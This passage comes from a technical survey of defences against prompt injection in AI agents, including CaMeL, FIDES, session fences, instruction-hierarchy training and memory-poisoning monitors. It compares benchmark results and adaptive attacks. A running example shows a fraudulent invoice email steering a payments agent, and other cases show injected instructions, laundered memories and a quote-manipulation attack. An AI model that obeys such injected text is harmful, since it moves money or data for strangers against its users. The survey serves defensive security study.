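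If part of a tool's result would lower the prompt's label, FIDES prevents this by storing that part in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. Unlike the dual-model pattern, which hides everything the tools return, FIDES leaves trusted fields visible. For example, if the mail server has verified an email's sender address, the model can read the address while the body stays hidden.

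The model can then query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the answer in advance to a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form in the label, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and cannot hold an instruction. A policy may let the agent act on such an answer. The sender of an email still controls that bit, so they can determine whether the agent treats the email as an invoice, but not what else the agent does.

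### The invoice under three policies

Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. FIDES handles it as follows:

1. The request enters the prompt as trusted text.
2. The agent reads the email. The body is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable.
3. The quarantined model extracts the amount as a number. FIDES stores 4,200 in a second variable with the label U.
4. The agent looks up the supplier's account in the bank details, which are trusted.
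5. The agent calls the payment tool with the account and the name of the second variable. FIDES fills in 4,200 and checks the labels against its policy.

The result depends on what the policy requires of the payment call. The table compares the intended payment with one for a false amount and one to the account named in the email:

| The policy requires | 4,200 to the account on file | 42,000 to the account on file | 4,200 to the account in the email |
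|---|---|---|---|
| a trusted decision and trusted arguments | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| a trusted decision and a trusted account | allow | allow | refuse |
| a trusted decision only | allow | allow | allow |

Costa and colleagues use the first policy for actions with serious consequences. Under it, as under Biba's model, the bill goes unpaid. The second policy follows their example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. It stops the fraud and allows the bill to be paid, but whoever wrote it has chosen to accept any amount a stranger names. FIDES can enforce that choice but provides no evidence that it is wise. Clark and Wilson's "record invoice" program would have compared the amount with the order.

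FIDES also checks confidentiality. It lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it, so the agent could not email the ledger to the supplier even if an injection caused it to try.

### A low-water mark for tools

A fence is a simpler defence that does not label values. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, or as soon as it does, a monitor removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. With a session fence, the agent gets the tools back only by starting a new session with an empty prompt. LOMAC similarly made an administrator log in again after the shell had read a stranger's note.

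To judge such defences, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner writes from the user's request, and run under the same monitor. The reference agent reads the same kinds of untrusted text but never obeys instructions in it. An agent has relative integrity if anything an attacker can make it do, some attacker could also make the reference agent do.

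To make this precise, Dongol records each run τ as a list TE(τ) of its trusted inputs and its effects, in order. An effect is an action the monitor allowed. If the user asks for a bill to be paid and the agent pays Bob £100, the list is [task, pay(Bob, 100)]. The untrusted bill does not appear. Relative integrity then requires:

for every run τ of the agent that has a sibling, some run τ̂ of the reference has TE(τ̂) = TE(τ)

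A sibling is another run with the same trusted inputs but a different list, and τ̂ must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as τ. The sibling condition limits the test to behaviour that can change while the trusted inputs stay the same. An agent that pays both Bob and a stranger called Mallory whatever the bill contains has a bug, but it passes the test.

Dongol's example is an agent whose task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email:

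| Instruction in the invoice, which the agent obeys | Could the reference do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | holds |
| change the payee to Mallory | yes, if an invoice names Mallory as payee | holds |
| also pay Mallory £1,000 | no, the reference pays only once | fails |
| delete Bob's email afterwards | no, the reference deletes nothing | fails |

The second row matters for the 4,200 invoice. If the plan takes the account number from the email, the fraudster can write an invoice with a false account number, and the theft counts as part of the task under relative integrity. Dongol holds that the weakness is then in the plan and that people should fix it there. If the plan took the account number from the bank details instead, the reference would pay the right supplier, and an injected change of account would fail the test.

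The proof that a fence gives relative integrity relies on the monitor refusing, throughout a run, every tool an injection could call whenever the prompt contains untrusted text.

1. At the start the prompt holds no untrusted text, so the model has no injected instruction to obey.
2. When untrusted text first enters the prompt, the monitor removes the tools in the same step.
3. If the model obeys an injected instruction, the monitor refuses the call. The refused call has no effect and only delays the plan's next step.
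4. A fresh session empties the prompt before the monitor returns the tools, so the fact is true again.

The agent therefore produces the same list as a reference agent that read the same text. Dongol checked the argument with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The argument covers every plan and every choice of when the model obeys, as long as the attacker fixes that schedule in advance, each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and no trusted input returns the tools early. For runs that never end, it also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying.

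In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol gives an example in which an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool. An injection in the email can send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool between the two reads, the injection can still send any private data the agent already held. To prevent both leaks, the agent must lose the tool before it reads the email or at the same moment, and must not get it back while the email is still in the prompt.

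A fence also blocks legitimate work. In Dongol's model of an AgentDojo banking task, an agent reads a bill containing an instruction to pay the attacker as well. An undefended agent pays both the bill and the attacker, while a fence around the payment tool stops both payments. A list of approved payees would stop that attack and still let the agent pay the bill, but it would not stop an injection from making the agent pay an approved supplier twice.

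A session fence is less strict than Biba's low-water mark in one respect, since it only requires that the email's text not return to the prompt. The plan's memory survives into a new session, so the agent could save the figure 4,200, start one and pay. Biba's rule would mark the saved figure as low-integrity and lower the new session's integrity level as soon as the session read it.

### What the tests found

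Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel booking and Slack messaging. The paper that introduced it, *AgentDojo* (2024), lists 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Each case pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. AgentDojo places the injection inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and ordinary code then checks the outcome, for example whether money has moved.

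Narisetty and colleagues report that on this benchmark CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later reruns confirmed CaMeL's security result better than its task result. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 31.0% of tasks under attack and 29.9% without one. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL as a baseline for a rival system, so it may understate CaMeL's performance. *CapLite* (2026), which also promotes a rival, counts 20 successful attacks on CaMeL out of 13,935 across 15 models. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per episode, over three times the undefended agent's 28,000. CapLite is aimed at small models, so this difference in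 token use may not carry over to larger ones.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because nothing stopped the model in FIDES from opening untrusted variables and continuing. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. Both zeros depend on Costa and colleagues' own review. AgentDojo's code counted 3 successes against FIDES and 20 against the ordinary agent, but they excluded these because the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or because the injection had altered only text.

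Their figures for completed tasks, with no attack present, show the cost of the checks and how much of it FIDES recovers:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows a low-water mark agent, which lost more than half of its completed tasks in banking. FIDES did better everywhere except travel, where the low-water mark agent lost nothing because many tools are allowed to run on untrusted data. GPT-4o also had trouble using variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

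Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES refuses the resulting payment because the file is untrusted, even though the user asked for it. A better model will not remove this limit, because no label can distinguish such a payment from one caused by an injection. For these tasks, someone needs to decide when untrusted data may direct an action.

AgentDojo has also become a weaker test of security. *APPA* (2026) leaves it out because leading models now resist its injections without any defence, and because its short tasks end soon after the agent reads the data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models, one of them Anthropic's Fable 5, had an attack success rate of zero on the banking tasks with no defence, though the sample was only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition. In the tests with a defence, the models still made seven tool calls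 that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the check outside the model blocked them all.

*APPA*'s own tests used a different benchmark, with attacks that still worked. With policies switched off, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. One FIDES configuration completed 35.8% to 45.0% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 69.2% to 76.7% for APPA. *APPA* notes that these figures apply only to the configurations tested, not to every policy FIDES could enforce.

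Nearly all of these results come from attacks whose writers had not seen the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences, which tried to detect injections or train models to resist them, also did well on fixed tests until researchers designed attacks against them. They ran attacks of this kind only on Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written rules, and only with a small model. *AutoDojo* (2026) partly addresses this by generating attacks automatically. Its success rates against CaMeL and a system called DRIFT stayed in the low single digits. That is encouraging, though an attacker who studied a particular company's policy might do better.

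### Influence that leaves no copy

Denning's example of the rush payment has a direct counterpart in agents. Suppose CaMeL's program uses the quarantined model to check whether a supplier's email is urgent, then pays today if it is and on Friday if it isn't. The email determines which date is chosen, but a tracker that follows only copied values marks that date as trusted because both dates are written in the trusted program.

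CaMeL can address this because its plan is a program whose branches the interpreter can track. Its strict mode treats values that depend on an untrusted choice as untrusted. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested an attack that changes the data an agent relies on. The attack succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal mode and never against the strict mode. The paper adds that writing complete policies is much harder in real settings. Strict tracking also makes more values untrusted, so the same policy will block more legitimate actions.

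A language model has no branches to inspect. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that older trackers follow data through memory locations, whereas a model may paraphrase a text or let it influence a later choice of tool. FIDES handles this by giving everything the model writes the label of its whole prompt, which is safe but often too restrictive. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone.

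Some leaks remain. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two against their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that the attacker triggers. The designers also discussed a third, through timing, which their implementation reduces. Costa and colleagues do not claim that FIDES stops such leaks either, and an outsider who can see the order of its tool calls may learn something about the data behind them. They argue that full noninterference would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret, so they accept a weaker guarantee, as web browsers do. In the invoice example, a stranger might therefore influence when the company pays, but the policy still controls which account receives the money.

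### Labels that are wrong at the source

Biba's proof depends on correct labels, and so does every design here. CaMeL and FIDES normally treat the user's own message as trusted, so if the manager pastes the fraudster's email into the request, they treat the fraudster's instruction as the manager's own. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES also trusts data that a developer forgets to label. One new tool without labels could let a stranger's text reach the payment call.

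AgentDojo cannot measure how often trust labels are wrong. It has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections targeted it. This guaranteed that their labels were right for those attacks, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will target.

Defenders can answer that labelling sources is a smaller job than judging every email. A company labels a source once, and an auditor can review the list. If the system treated unlabelled data as untrusted, a forgotten label would block a task instead of allowing a fraudulent payment. But some sources mix trusted and untrusted data. Dongol warns that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. Checking the sender's address helps with forged emails, but not when a fraudster has taken over the supplier's real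 mailbox.

### Harm through text alone

All of these systems check tool calls, so they can miss an injection that changes only what the agent tells its user. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. In the invoice case, the agent might report that the supplier has changed banks and advise the manager to update the records. If the manager does so, the next payment will use the fraudster's account from the trusted file, and every label on the payment will be correct.

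CaMeL excludes such harms from its goals, according to Narisetty and colleagues. An external monitor can control what the agent does but cannot judge whether a summary is accurate. The exclusion is defensible if a person checks the advice before acting on it, as Clark and Wilson expected of the clerk who maintains the bank details.

Defending against attacks is harder when other software acts on a model's output. In EchoLeak, an attack Dongol analyses, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot include an image in its reply. The image's web address contained the user's private data, and the user's software sent the data out when it fetched the image.

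Policies can also cover the final answer. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could check a reply before showing it, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* extended CaMeL's policies in this way for its tests. However, a rule that blocked all untrusted text in replies would also stop the agent from summarising the supplier's email for the manager.

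## The case for training the model to tell instructions from data

CaMeL and FIDES check where a value came from, but not what an email means. A clerk who reads that a supplier has changed banks might call the supplier on the number in the company's files, whereas a label-tracking system refuses the new account number. Proponents of training argue that much of an agent's useful work is reading and judging strangers' text, so developers should train the model to judge well and let it read that text.

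### What labels leave undecided

Suppose the manager tells the agent to pay the bills in a shared folder and follow the payment instructions on each one. One bill has an instruction to pay in two equal instalments. Another has an instruction to send 1,000 to an unrelated account first. Both instructions have the same label, so a policy based on labels must block both or allow both. A sensible clerk would follow the first and question the second, because only the first is the kind of instruction the manager had in mind. FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because of requests like the manager's.

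Labels help even less when the agent's output is advice. If a supplier's boast sways the agent's choice among three quotes, a monitor has no forbidden tool call to block. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* rates eleven defences against its four properties. It credits CaMeL with full protection of instructions and data flow but none of judgement. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection, which try to delete injected text before the agent reads it, get partial credit for judgement. But they look for hidden commands, so they would probably leave the boast in place.

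### Biba's ring policy with a trained checker

Letting the model read anything and judge for itself what to trust amounts to Biba's ring policy, so the safety of the ledger depends on how well the model checks its own input. Biba accepted relying on a program to check its own input only for the security kernel, whose checks were narrow enough to specify.

A language model has to decide whether a sentence is an instruction and, if so, whether the user would want the agent to follow it. Nobody has a specification for these decisions, so developers test the model by attacking it and counting how often it fails.

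The ring policy still forbids writing upward, so trusting the model's judgement about what it reads is compatible with limiting what it can write.

### How developers train the distinction

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an early version in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the sources of text in a prompt, with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's messages second, and tool outputs and other outside text last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it agrees with the higher-ranked ones. They taught this with two kinds of example:

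- For instructions that agree, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the lower-ranked instruction had been absent. They treated every instruction in a tool output as conflicting.

For the payments agent, an example of the second kind would be an invoice with the added line "send 1,000 to this account first". The agent should make the same tool calls as it would for the invoice without that line. This turns noninterference into a training target, since adding an injection to the untrusted input should not change the trusted output. But training rewards the model for meeting the target only on the examples it sees, so developers have to test whether it also meets the target on an email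 nobody anticipated.

Adversarial training supplies harder examples:

1. An attacker, which may be a person or another model, plants an injection in a simulated email or web page.
2. The model works on the user's task in the simulation.
3. Software checks whether the model finished the task and whether it carried out the planted instruction.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the good outcome more likely.
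5. The attacker looks for injections that still work, and the cycle repeats.

The check in step 3 has to test whether the model completes its task as well as whether it resists the attack, because a model that ignored every email would resist every injection but fail to pay the bills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that some developers use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make agents prioritize security in their reasoning.

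### How often injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic claimed in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model. Willison transcribed the figures from its chart, which shows how often attackers succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

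| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Extra attempts helped the attackers much less than they would have if each attempt had been independent. One likely reason is that some test cases were harder than others. If 37% of the cases resisted every attack and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, attackers would succeed in about 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. Three numbers are too few to establish that the cases divided this way, but any variation in difficulty would make extra attempts help less.

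The flattening offers a company little reassurance, because the company does not know whether its own agent resembles the resistant cases. The attacks also came from a fixed pool, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (the safety report that accompanies a release). Gray Swan had collected them from thousands of expert attackers and kept those that worked on several models. New attacks written by a fraudster might succeed more often.

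Narisetty and colleagues attribute this series to tests of coding agents, but the system card's coding results are different. In the system card's tests, an automated attacker called Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 when the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting). The series' 1, 10 and 100 attempts match a separate benchmark, Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic published one chart of that benchmark for injections hidden in outside data and another that added attacks by the user. The announcement's chart is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either set. If it includes attacks by the user, the figures may overstate how often a stranger could succeed with an email attack.

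### Results from July 2026

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios in which hidden text is meant to cause serious harm, such as destroying data or making an unintended payment, and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

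Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from a company other than Anthropic, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic published the comparison and had an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. VentureBeat compared what developers had disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and found that only Anthropic had published success rates by type of task and number of attempts.

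Anthropic also tested attackers who refine their injections by interacting with a model. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test. Probes are detectors that inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

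| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 7.03% (23) | 0.31% (7) | 0.45% (8) |
| Coding, with probes | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 2.09% (15) | 0.09% (5) | 0.41% (11) |
| Computer use | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 7.14% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.82% (4) |
| Computer use, with probes | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 5.11% (8) | 1.46% (4) | 0.46% (3) |
| Browser | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 31.5% (81) | 0.93% (9) | 29.7% (71) |
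| Browser, with auto mode | 0% (0 of 129) | 0.08% (1) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in every test. But a model that resists attacks on one kind of task may not resist them on another. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in the browser, even though attackers given 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

Many targets can also be vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. Only 0.56% of coding attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but at least one of 200 attempts worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The coding attackers also weren't fully adapted to Opus 5, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. But real attackers rarely get to rehearse against the exact system they target, and repeated failures may expose them. For these reasons, Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately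 generous to the attacker.

The rates in different system cards cannot show a trend over time. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all 200 attempts in its system card's computer-use tests, while attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 scenarios. The later model may have been worse at resisting attacks, or the attacks may have improved. Anthropic had promised to develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5's result.

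### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested defences more severely in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and designed new attacks with each defence in mind. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of the 12 then failed more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
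|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | above 95% |
| Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| PromptGuard, Model Armor | separate detectors screen the text | above 90% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |

Human attackers reached 100%. Most of the defences in the table work by prompting or detection, so MetaSecAlign is the most direct evidence about trained judgement. Narisetty and colleagues also report results from Jia and colleagues on two similar training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark, and 46% to 88% of the time against SecAlign, depending on the benchmark. Those attacks used an automated search that needs access to the model's weights, which a fraudster would not have for a proprietary model.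 Non-adaptive attacks still succeeded 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks against GPT-4o-mini, which relied on the instruction hierarchy.

Defenders of training can reply that these were mostly small models or research methods, and that the leading developers have since trained far larger models against adaptive attackers. The results for Opus 5 support them. But nearly all of the 12 defences also had low reported attack success rates before anyone designed attacks against them specifically. OpenAI, which trains its models against injection, has written that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

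### What would settle the dispute

The two approaches need the same test, in which attackers who know the defence get the same number of attempts against each, and testers count completed tasks as well as successful attacks. Narisetty and colleagues made a start on testing outside enforcement with a small trial of the rule-checking system Progent. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The trial used a single attack template and a model with seven billion parameters, so a stronger attacker might still get through.

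The test would also have to include decisions that move no money, such as the choice among three quotes. A benchmark that only checks whether a payment went to the wrong account cannot measure the agent's judgement. If trained models kept their low attack success rates on unfamiliar tasks after hundreds of adaptive attempts, there would be little reason to give up the tasks that labels block. If attackers broke the label systems as they broke the 12 earlier defences, the main argument for those systems would fail.

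A formula in *AgentSecBench* helps explain why many developers want both. Let q be the probability that a harmful instruction reaches the model, p the probability that the model then proposes the harmful action, and r the probability that a later check fails to stop it. If the model never invents the harmful action by itself, the risk that the action takes place is at most

r × q × p

Training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions, hiding untrusted text makes it less likely to see them, and checking tool calls makes it less likely that a harmful call goes through. An agent that has to read a whole email will see any instructions hidden in it, so its safety depends on training and on checking tool calls.

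A written rule that the account number must come from the bank details makes r zero for an attack that substitutes an account, but leaves it at one for an attack that changes the amount. A trained model may catch either attack, but it isn't guaranteed to. The company could therefore use the rule to protect the account number and the model to detect bills that look odd.

The browser results show how much a second layer can help. Auto mode cut the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. Opus 5 also reached zero, though Mythos 5 had been eight times as vulnerable without auto mode. The Decoder notes that Opus 5's zero holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic designed the probes and the classifier to fail independently, since the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. But both rely on learned detection, as PromptGuard did, and the card does not describe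 attackers who had adapted to both layers together. In coding, probes alone barely helped Mythos 5, and attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with probes and 8 without.

A Frontier Model Forum brief gives a practical reason for combining the two approaches. Fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness, so developers add trained classifiers. But the brief advises against relying on detection alone, and recommends limits on tools and actions that no text in the prompt can override. These limits cannot determine whether a consultant's bill for 4,200 is fair, so the company needs a person or a model to read the bill and judge it.

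## Who may turn untrusted data into trusted data

An integrity model must allow some endorsement, the deliberate raising of data's integrity level, if the company is to pay its bills. The models differ in who endorses data and in how much else becomes trusted as a result.

### Three places to put the decision

In Biba's model, only trusted processes may turn untrusted data into trusted data. Their exemption from the model's rules covers everything they do, as it did for sshd under LOMAC. Clark and Wilson give this job to programs that people certify under rule C5.

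Programming languages that track information flow narrow the exemption to a single statement. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define an operation endorse(e, ℓ) that returns the value of e unchanged and raises its integrity label to ℓ. The operation doesn't check the value, but marks a place where the developer claims that the security policy holds whatever the value is. The accompanying definition of security treats every endorsed expression as if it could take any value.

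In one example, a customer chooses which of two paid documents to receive. The seller doesn't care which one it is, so endorsing the choice as trusted is safe. A false amount or account number matters a great deal to the company, so the developer has to check each one before endorsing it and let only acceptable values through. If the order is for 60 chairs at 70 each, the only acceptable amount is 4,200.

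### When the attacker triggers the upgrade

The first precise condition on such steps came from work on secrecy. Declassification means deliberately lowering a secrecy level, as when a login program tells a stranger whether a password was right. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed that declassification should be robust, meaning that an attacker who alters untrusted data learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails the test:

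p := u × s

Here p is public, s is secret, and u is untrusted and starts at zero. Someone who only watches sees p become zero, but an attacker who first sets u to 1 sees the secret. As Zdancewic states the requirement, every party whose restrictions the decision weakens must be able to trust that decision.

Raising integrity needs the same protection. Suppose a developer writes this payment program:

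```
account = bank_details("the supplier")
if "bank change confirmed" in email:
    account = endorse(account_in(email))
pay(account, 4200)
```

The developer meant the phrase to show that somebody had checked the change. But the fraudster writes the email, and so decides whether the program endorses the new account. Myers and colleagues analyse a program with the same structure, in which one untrusted variable determines whether the program endorses another. Their compile-time check forbids endorsement inside a branch selected by untrusted data, so it rejects the program.

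The payment program would pass the check if the condition were a flag that only the supplier clerk could set. It would also pass if the developer deleted the condition, and it would then endorse the account number in any email. The check prevents outsiders from triggering an upgrade, but the developer still has to judge whether to trust the value.

### Values the supplier could not have known

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes another way to abuse endorsement. Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer, and the labels prevent them from reading either bid until the auctioneer opens both. Because the two bids have the same secrecy label, the flow rules let a program set Bob's bid to Alice's plus 1 without Bob seeing hers. The auctioneer then endorses the result as Bob's own bid, and Bob wins the auction.

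The remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read it. Bob could not read Alice's bid or a number computed from it, so the system would not endorse such a number from him. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification.

An attacker can carry out this attack on an agent with one sentence of plain English. Suppose the company asks for three quotes for chairs and one supplier replies, "Our price is 10 below your lowest other quote." If the other quotes are 4,200 and 4,500, an agent that has read all three replies may record 4,190. That number is in the right format and came from an approved supplier, but the supplier never knew the 4,200 it was based on. A system that kept FIDES's lists of permitted readers could refuse to endorse the number, because the label on 4,190 would exclude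 the supplier who was supposed to have sent it.

Kanniwadi and Myers restate all of these properties in one form. A program p is secure if, for every real attacker Aᵣ, there is a weaker attacker Aᵢ with

⟦p | Aᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦p | Aᵢ⟧

where ⟦p | A⟧ is the program's trusted output together with anything the attacker can reveal. Each property weakens the attacker differently. Mauling means changing data as a function of other data that the attacker may be unable to read, as Bob did.

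| Property | What the weaker attacker may read | What the weaker attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | nothing | nothing |
| Robust declassification | public data | nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | nothing | untrusted data, without mauling |
| Nonmalleable information flow | public data | untrusted data, without mauling |

They also proved, and checked with the proof assistant Rocq, that any attack on a program that passes their type checker is equivalent to one that acts only at the endorse and declassify statements. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those statements. The proof covers a small language of assignments, branches and loops, so it could apply to the software around an agent's model but not to the model.

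None of this stops the invoice fraud. The fraudster knows the new account number, so endorsing it is perfectly transparent.

### The changed bank account, four ways

An agent's designer has four main ways to endorse a value from an email.

Parsing untrusted data into a narrow type means accepting only a restricted set of values, such as ten-digit numbers. A ten-digit field cannot hold an order to delete the ledger, but a fraudster can still put a harmful number in it. A narrow type is safe when every value it allows is harmless, for example when an email can only determine which folder it goes into.

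Checking the account number in the email against the stored bank details stops the fraud, because the numbers differ, but it also stops an honest change of account. When the numbers match, the one in the email adds nothing, since the program could have used the stored one. Matching is more useful for the amount, which the "record invoice" program already checks against the order.

With independent corroboration, a system accepts a new value once sources other than the email confirm it, such as the supplier's bank and a registry of suppliers. This stops the fraud unless the fraudster controls enough of the sources. But if the supplier clerk has copied the new account from the email into the registry, the registry is not an independent source.

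User approval leaves the decision to the manager. The manager will discover the fraud if they call the supplier on the number in the company's files, but not if they only reread the email, which will be as convincing to them as it was to the agent.

| Route | Fraudster's account | Honest change of bank |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow type | accepted | accepted |
| Stored record | refused | refused until someone updates the record |
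| Independent corroboration | refused, unless the sources are compromised or copy the email | accepted once the sources confirm it |
| User approval | depends on what the manager checks | depends on what the manager checks |

Only corroboration separates the two cases without relying on the manager's attention. Updating the stored bank details is also an endorsement, so matching against them still leaves the question of who may edit them.

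### Origin-bound authority for agent memory

The problem gets harder over time. An agent may read the new account number in January, save it in a note in its own words, and pay an invoice in March, when nothing in the note shows that a stranger supplied the number. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering. It also happens when a trusted tool returns text that an attacker fed into it, or when an attacker plants several notes that agree with one another.

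In Louck's design, a monitor labels each memory by the channel it arrived on and never by its content. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted. When the agent tries to pay in March, the monitor works as follows:

1. It takes the account number from the payment call and looks for untrusted memories that suggested it. If it finds none, it allows the payment.
2. Otherwise, it counts the independent trusted sources that confirm the number. Two are enough.
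3. If there are fewer than two, it looks for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment.
4. Without that approval, it refuses.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and draw on no common data.

Louck described the design in TLA+, a specification language, and used the program TLC to explore every reachable state. The first of three theorems is that a monitor eventually allows a forbidden action if it judges memories by their content, or by a record of derivation that paraphrasing can erase. The second is that the model also becomes insecure without labels fixed when memories are written. The third is that the full design is secure in all 3,270 reachable states.

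These results cover a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. Louck also used TLC to check that no single step can break the security condition, starting from any state that satisfies a stated invariant. The extension to any number of memories and sessions is argued by hand, and the argument is short because the monitor's rule for allowing an action is the security condition itself. The assumptions that every channel's label is correct and that the monitor can tell which memory a value came from are harder to justify. An agent that assembled an account number from several harmless-looking fragments might violate the second assumption.

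Louck presents this as nonmalleable information flow for agent memory, but the condition differs from that of Cecchetti and colleagues, who require the supplier of a value to be able to read it. Louck instead requires trusted parties to vouch for the value. The quote of 4,190 would fail Cecchetti and colleagues' condition even if two trusted sources confirmed it.

In tests on eight models, laundered memories caused the attacker's action 68% of the time without a defence. With Louck's monitor, they caused it in none of the 192 trials for each kind of laundering. They also succeeded 68% of the time against a stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck configured that stand-in to trust everything in memory. As *PerMIT* notes, its failure doesn't show that every deployment of those systems would fail.

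When Louck removed endorsement, so that no data could gain trust, no attack succeeded, but completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%. In another test, attacks still failed when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Requiring three sources brought the success rate back to zero. Louck did not measure how often a real company has even two independent sources for a routine payment. Where a company doesn't, the user makes the decision.

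### PerMIT's confirmation gate

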